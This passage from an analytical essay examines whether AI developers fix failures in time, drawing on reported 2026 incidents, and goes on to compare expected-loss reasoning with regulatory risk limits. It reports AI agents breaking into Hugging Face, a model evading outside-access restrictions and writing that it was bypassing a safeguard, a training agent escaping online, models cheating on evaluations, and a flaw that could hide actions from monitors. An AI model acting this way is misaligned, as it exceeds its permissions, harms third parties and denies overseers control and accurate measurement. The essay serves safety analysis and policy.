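2. Somebody notices them and tells the people who can act.
3. Engineers can find the cause and remove it.
4. The repair still works in more capable systems.
5. The repair arrives before the next large failure.

If each of the five premises held for nine faults in ten, independently of the others, developers would repair 0.9⁵, or 59%, of faults in time. The other 41% may well include the most dangerous ones. Faults are harder to notice and diagnose in an agent that conceals what it does, and a fault that needs wide access to cause trouble may not appear at all while the stakes are low.

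### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agent reliability, make a broader case for learning from experience. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill. They argue that an AI system would have to do minor jobs well before anyone gave it important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail at the minor jobs and never be given the important ones.

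Since nobody can predict every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure.

Resilience makes the argument for gradual deployment less dependent on developers fixing faults in time. A company that keeps separate, recent backups can survive an agent that deletes its database, even if the developer fixes the fault a month too late. But resilience helps only with harm that people can recover from.

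The Hugging Face intrusion supports their case for resilience, because the company detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. But it also weakens their case, because the agents took access to the company's systems during a test rather than being given it as a reward for good performance elsewhere. The caution of hospitals and banks about adopting AI would therefore not have protected anyone.

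### The objection that the decisive test comes once

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument for gradual deployment. They are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. They argue that researchers can do all their experiments before AI systems could overpower humanity, but their methods have to work after that point, on the first attempt. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot reach after launch.

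They argue that training rewards behaviour without giving anyone direct control over what a system ends up pursuing. A system that cannot escape correction may behave well because misbehaviour would fail, or because it has never had a real opportunity. Its good record is then weak evidence of how a stronger system that could escape correction would behave. If that stronger system turns out to have the wrong goals, people will not be able to switch it off and try again.

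Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that small failures happen and that engineers repair many of them. They mainly deny that these repairs would work on a system that can resist correction. They also doubt that people would notice the problem beforehand, since a capable system might hide it, and they think nobody could repair the system after the decisive failure. A long list of successful repairs to today's models therefore cannot refute their argument.

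In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier replied that the idea of a single attempt depends on a sharp jump in ability, an assumption the book does little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can study systems that closely resemble the first dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that safety has to come from a system's goals. Monitoring, restricted access and better defences can limit what a system does even if its goals are wrong.

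Gradual growth in capability doesn't entirely remove the problem, because some system will still be the first that could escape. If it is only slightly more capable than the one before, most lessons from earlier systems should apply to it. But any behaviour that depends on whether an escape would succeed could change abruptly, even if ability doesn't. Researchers can stage fake opportunities to escape to look for such behaviour, but a model that recognises the test may not act on them.

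The events of 2026 show how well the five premises held for systems that people could correct. They cannot settle this dispute, because people could still shut down every system involved.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Early in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It also kept trying to get around restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user.

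In one test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on Slack. The model followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public website, after spending about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method and used it to set new records. The harm was trivial, but the case shows that a developer may be unable to take back what an agent has published.

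OpenAI's tests had missed these failures. After they occurred, OpenAI paused access and added new tests and a monitor that can stop a session. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. That judgement seems to have depended partly on their outcomes. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to enter other employees' machines.

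On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access returned. The episode is the best example from 2026 of gradual deployment working as intended, because the failures happened in limited use, did little damage and led to repairs before more people got access.

But the safeguards covered only part of what OpenAI did with its models. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion earlier that month ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. The research model that did most of the work in the intrusion was also unusually persistent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* treats it as a version of the long-running model but allows that the two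 may be distinct. If they are closely related, OpenAI had recognised the danger and built a defence, but had not applied it where the model was most dangerous.

### Warnings that nobody passed on

Many people called the intrusion a "warning shot". Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. In that sense, the failure did come before anything catastrophic.

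Smaller warnings had also appeared, starting with the agents that OpenAI staff saw online in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. Metz and Stone report that agents also began finding login credentials for Hugging Face around that time, although OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the later breach. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

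Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, identifies several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* describes the same problem as a failure to raise the alarm. This is an ordinary organisational failure, similar to Transocean's failure to pass on the lessons of its near miss in the North Sea, and it can happen without any deception by an AI. More monitoring alone would not have solved the problem, because people had already seen the agents online.

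### Finding the cause, and whether the repair lasts

OpenAI took longer to identify the cause of the intrusion than to identify the models responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Engineers respond to a security issue by closing holes in the network, but misaligned strategies also require a change in training, since the same tendency could cause harm through tools the agent has permission to use.

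OpenAI had already worked on this tendency a year earlier. Its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The unreleased research model may not have had the same training, so the intrusion alone does not show that the repair wore off. Released models provide better evidence. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within its limits.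 Repairs therefore only sometimes carry over to stronger models, so developers have to check each new model for problems they have solved before.

Such checks get harder when a model cheats. METR estimated Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. A developer that doesn't know what a model can do will struggle to decide how much access is safe.

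Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's repairs to the long-running model did not fix the underlying cause, and that nobody yet knows how to change training so that models stop looking for ways around restrictions. The criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI did retrain the model to retain its instructions. But forgetting explains only some of the behaviour, since in at least one case the model explicitly wrote that it was getting around a safeguard.

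### The September breakout

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI cut back the connections that models in training might use to reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. In September, an agent in training got online anyway and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI called this the first security incident of its kind since July. It paused training of its most capable models and later that month shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

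During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its training environments. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a connection. The repairs after July had therefore missed many vulnerabilities, which OpenAI discovered only after another agent had escaped.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access. The search also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so the fix protected hardly anyone for about eight months.

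### What outsiders can check

In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

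OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as tests of its models that help confirm its safety claims. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors also cover internal material, such as source code and monitoring systems.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers unnoticed | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
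| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face case as an example. That would have been the closest equivalent to an air crash investigation. As Mowshowitz points out on thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff might discuss a warning before anyone writes a formal report.

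Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had made the promise. All three worked closely on METR's investigation of the intrusion and know the subject well, but their dispute with the company may bias their view.

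### Repairing one failure or removing its kind

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks developers mostly patch problems as an afterthought. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he sees no guarantee that future models won't do similar things, and he expects more incidents.

Repairing flaws one at a time works especially badly against a persistent agent. Suppose a training environment has 20 outside connections, two of them flawed. An agent that tries two at random and then gives up has a 19% chance of getting out. If engineers repair one of the flaws, that chance drops to 10%. An agent that tries all 20 gets out either way. So a repair that halves the risk from an older model may not reduce the risk from a newer, more persistent one.

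Cutting off internet access is a more thorough repair because a flaw in any of those 20 connections no longer matters. It prevents a whole kind of failure for as long as the barrier holds. Customers want agents that can use the internet, though, so this repair protects training but can't be used in most products.

For products, developers have to remove the tendency itself, or at least make it much weaker. Astra never attacked the off-limits service in the planted-flag test, and this is the best evidence that OpenAI has made progress, because the company had not trained Astra on that exercise. The evidence would be stronger if Astra and the next few models showed the same restraint across many unfamiliar settings.

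### Has recurrence fallen?

OpenAI's four best-documented episodes of 2026 suggest some improvement in how it finds failures.

| Episode | How it came to light | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, first half of the year | Monitoring of limited internal use | A public website, in one case |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Another company's internal systems |
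| Outside chatbot, September | OpenAI discovered it | A chatbot on the internet |
| Email-copying scripts, October | Automatic monitoring | Nothing, because the scripts never ran |

Since July, OpenAI has caught the known cases itself, and they have done less harm. But four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the table includes only failures that somebody found. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the summer and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, so it evidently did not catch all of those actions promptly.

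The time since the last breakout is also too short to show whether breakouts have become less frequent. The July and September breakouts were about ten weeks apart. If such events happen every ten weeks on average, the chance of seeing none in the seven weeks after training resumed is e^(−0.7), or about 50%, even without any improvement. OpenAI would need about 30 weeks without a breakout to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and by then it will probably be training different models.

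### A record that would show learning is ahead

The number of repairs is a poor measure of learning. Suppose each new model brings five new kinds of serious failure, and the developer removes four kinds before the next model arrives. Despite four repairs per release, the number of unsolved problems grows by one each time. The developer is learning fast enough only if the total danger from unsolved problems shrinks. That danger depends on how many problems there are, how much harm each could do, and how widely people use the models.

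Nobody can count the failures that have yet to appear, but some signs would be strong evidence that developers were catching up. Developers would find most new kinds of serious failure in their own tests and limited trials, before outsiders were harmed. Kinds of failure they had declared solved would stay rare in later models, including in tests those models had never trained on. Developers would also respond effectively to the first sign of a problem before it grew into a serious failure. In the Hugging Face case, the response came about eight weeks after the first sign, but the intrusion began in less than seven.

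A developer could help outsiders judge whether it learns from failures in time by publishing four facts about every serious failure: when the first sign appeared, when someone with the power to stop the system learned of it, when the repair was in place, and whether any later model failed in the same way. It would have to include failures that its reviewers found months later, because leaving them out would make its responses look faster than they were.

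## How to weigh average gains against rare disasters

Even with complete records of past failures, a company or regulator would have to decide how much risk of disaster to accept in return for fewer ordinary losses. Suppose two AI systems do the same work. System A causes $10 million of small losses a year and cannot cause a large one. System B causes only $2 million of small losses a year, but each year it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $50 billion.

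### Comparing the averages

The simplest rule is to choose the system with the lower expected loss. For B this is

$2 million + (1/10,000 × $50 billion) = $7 million a year

which is $3 million less than A's.

B costs $8 million less than A in almost every year, but it would take 6,250 years of those savings to cover one $50 billion disaster. The rule makes most sense for someone who faces many such choices with unrelated risks. A government that approved 10,000 systems like B would save $80 billion a year in small losses and suffer one disaster a year on average. A company with a single system like B would probably never see the disaster, but if it happened, the savings would cover very little of it.

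Self-driving cars provide the best case for going by averages. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares two policies for regulators: allowing these cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they are nearly perfect. Across 500 scenarios for the future of driving, allowing them early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

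In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. More people die in the second scenario because they keep driving themselves in the meantime, and because the cars improve more slowly with fewer miles to learn from. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that introducing the cars early, rather than waiting until they are 75% to 90% safer, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

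These results are persuasive for cars because most crashes kill only a few people and are largely unrelated to one another. A faulty update that disabled the brakes of a million cars at once would be much more like B's disaster. Kalra worried about a different rare event, in which public backlash after one crash would stop the whole industry and so lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right time to start was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her spouse was running a self-driving vehicle company when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

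### Limits on tolerable risk

Many safety regulators refuse some risks however large the average benefit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), divides risks into three regions. It rules out unacceptable risks in all but exceptional cases. Broadly acceptable risks are so low that the regulator usually requires no further action to reduce them. Tolerable risks fall between these, and people may take them for their benefits if they keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. For a member of the public, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

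Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve the chance of B's disaster, reducing the expected loss by $2.5 million. The safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably have to buy it under ALARP, since $4 million is not grossly disproportionate to $2.5 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites critics who find the principle vague and think it discourages innovation.

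A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish scattered deaths from a disaster that kills many people at once. Regulators therefore also use F/N curves, which show how often accidents kill N or more people. An F/N curve is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with damage measured in deaths and frequency in place of probability. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and a system's curve must stay below it at every N.

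Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this limit on a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where British ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

Suppose B's disaster would also kill 1,000 people. The table compares the disaster's 1-in-10,000 yearly chance with three limits. Two come from a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. The third extends HSE's limit by assuming that an accident with 20 times as many deaths must be 20 times as rare.

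| Limit | Highest yearly chance of 1,000 deaths | B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for transporting dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| HSE's limit for industrial sites, extended | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times too high |
| Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 100,000 times too high |

B would fail two of these three tests and barely pass the third, even though its expected loss is lower. But the limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so they depend heavily on what each country or industry accepts. HSE cautions that its limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The limit may be even less suitable for AI.

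### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft designers, sets a lower permitted rate for each more severe type of failure.

| Possible effect of the failure | Highest average rate, approximately |
|---|---|
| Minor: physical discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
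| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

In the 1960s, British officials worked out a limit for Concorde of one in a billion flight hours for each possible catastrophic system failure. They estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. They therefore set a target of one in 10 million hours for all such faults together. Checking that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

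The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a limit for each kind of catastrophic failure, not for the whole aircraft. The FAA does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate, and the figure does not limit the total number of accidents. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year with all 100 kinds of failure exactly at the limit would average one catastrophic accident a year. If B ran day and night, the chance of its disaster would be about 1 in 88 million per hour, or 11 times the airliner limit for one kind of failure.

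Designers must also show that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. A calculated rate below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. These rules still depend on the manufacturer recognising which failures would be catastrophic. The 737 MAX's MCAS program relied on one sensor, and Boeing had not classified its failure as catastrophic.

### Limits for frontier AI

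Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose similar limits, which they call risk thresholds, for the most capable AI models. A company or regulator would decide in advance how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a new model may add to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a certain amount. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model has to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards.

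Koessler and colleagues want companies to use one to set the other:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit.
4. Require extra safeguards once a model reaches that level.

A common risk limit would let a company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder to call a risk acceptable just because a model is ready for release. But the company could still do so by lowering its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step towards the harm so that no one controls the final figure. They consider current estimates too unreliable to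 be the sole basis for a release decision.

The limit also has to specify which harms count. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total. If an AI developer set a separate limit for each danger, the total allowed risk would grow with every danger it added. Competition creates another problem if every company counts only the risk its model adds to that of its rivals' models, because each can then use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

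Companies have been less precise than the proposal. In 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by the likelihood and severity of harm. By June that year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on capability thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low", which outsiders can't compare with a numerical limit.

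The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for computing power but not for risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These measures must reflect how severe and how probable the risks are, but Koessler and colleagues cite no maximum probability in the act. Computing power can identify models that need a closer look, but it is a poor measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in access and safeguards.

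### Refusing any risk of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that no average benefit can justify a risk of ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back by playing on. Someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again, and taking that risk 10,000 times brings the total chance of ruin to 63%.

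Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Any probability of an infinite loss, however small, then outweighs any finite benefit. One objection is that this could forbid everything, even crossing a road, since nothing is perfectly safe. They reply that one pedestrian's death doesn't kill everyone else, and others may even learn from it. They want people to keep experimenting as long as each mistake stays local. They accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits for local harm, even for small amounts of nuclear power, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops because they believe these can spread and do irreversible damage worldwide.

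This reply deals with crossing the road, but other problems remain. Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk stays the same or falls too slowly. If a 1-in-10,000 annual risk halved every year, the chance of ruin over all time would be only about 1 in 5,000. Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes some choices impossible to rank. If a technology carried a tiny risk of ruin but also helped prevent a pandemic that could cause ruin, using it and banning it would both have infinite expected losses.

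By this standard, B is probably acceptable. A $50 billion loss would bankrupt most companies, but society could recover from it, and one estimate of Fukushima's cost is more than three times as high. The standard would rule B out if the harm could spread beyond anyone's control, as in the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from superhuman AI. How well the standard works therefore depends largely on whether people can agree in advance which harms would stay local.

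### Making the worst loss smaller

Choosing between A and B as they stand ignores the possibility of changing B. If its owner could keep any disaster to $1 billion, the expected loss would be

$2 million + (1/10,000 × $1 billion) = $2.1 million a year

The cap reduces the expected loss by $4.9 million without changing how often B fails. By expected value alone, it is worth having if it costs less than that, including the value of any useful work B can no longer do.

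Restricting what an agent can access can cap the loss from a mistake. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access key with far broader permissions than its task required. If the key had worked only on the test system, the same mistake would have been a nuisance. Payment limits can cap financial losses if they apply to the total and not only to each transaction. With only a $1,000 limit per transaction, an agent could still lose $1 billion in a million payments.

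Owners can also make actions reversible. For example, a deletion command can move files to storage that the agent cannot access and erase them only after 30 days. This protects against data loss but not leaks, which cannot be undone once outsiders have read the data.

Staggered updates limit how many customers a fault reaches. If B's disaster would come from a bad update, and the owner sends each update to 2% of customers before the rest, the loss could fall from $50 billion to $1 billion. This works only if the fault appears during the trial period and somebody notices it. If a fault stays hidden for six months, a one-week trial will miss it and the update will go out to everyone.

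Taleb and colleagues also recommend barriers that keep a shock from spreading, and prefer them to complicated interventions that may create new dangers. But barriers can fail. If B's cap failed in one disaster out of ten, the expected loss would still be only about $2.6 million, but a $50 billion loss would remain possible, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. An agent that looks for ways around restrictions could make both the disaster and the cap's failure more likely, so the owner should not assume they are independent.

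### When the probability is a guess

For a real AI system, nobody would know that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000. The table shows how the expected losses change if that figure is wrong.

| True yearly chance of disaster | System A | System B | System B with a $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $2.5 million | $2.01 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $7 million | $2.1 million |
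| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $52 million | $3 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $502 million | $12 million |

B is better than A only if the annual chance of a disaster is below 1 in 6,250, so A becomes the better choice if the true chance is more than 1.6 times the estimate. Testing can't show that the chance is below that threshold, because the rule of three would require 18,750 years without a disaster.

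Expected value can account for this uncertainty, but the answer then changes. If experts consider 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely to be right, the middle figure is still 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 2,700, because the highest figure contributes most of it. B's expected loss rises to $20.5 million, twice A's, so averaging favors A even though the middle estimate from the same evidence favors B. The $50 billion loss is also a guess, and heavy tails widen the gap between the middle estimate and the average.

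Tolerability tests are most sensitive to error when an estimate is close to the limit. At 1,000 deaths, B is exactly at the British transport limit, so a small error in the estimate could change whether it passes. A cautious regulator could require even the highest plausible estimate to be below the limit. With that estimate at 1 in 1,000, B would fail by a factor of ten. The FAA's ban on catastrophes from a single fault avoids part of the problem, because engineers can check for such a fault without knowing how often it occurs. AI developers could adopt a similar rule that no single wrong action by an agent can destroy both a company's data and its backups.

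People don't need to know the precise probability of ruin to try to avoid it. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a risk model are a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. That is a good answer to anyone who treats a lack of evidence as proof of safety. But people must still judge whether a suspected path to ruin is real, because they can imagine one for almost any new technology.

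Capping losses is the option that depends least on the guessed chance of disaster. With losses limited to $1 billion, B remains better than A until the chance of disaster reaches 1 in 125, which is 80 times the original estimate. The owner has to know that the cap will hold, but can test it without waiting for a disaster. For example, engineers can give an agent a copy of the company's systems, order it to delete everything it can reach, and time how long they take to restore the data.
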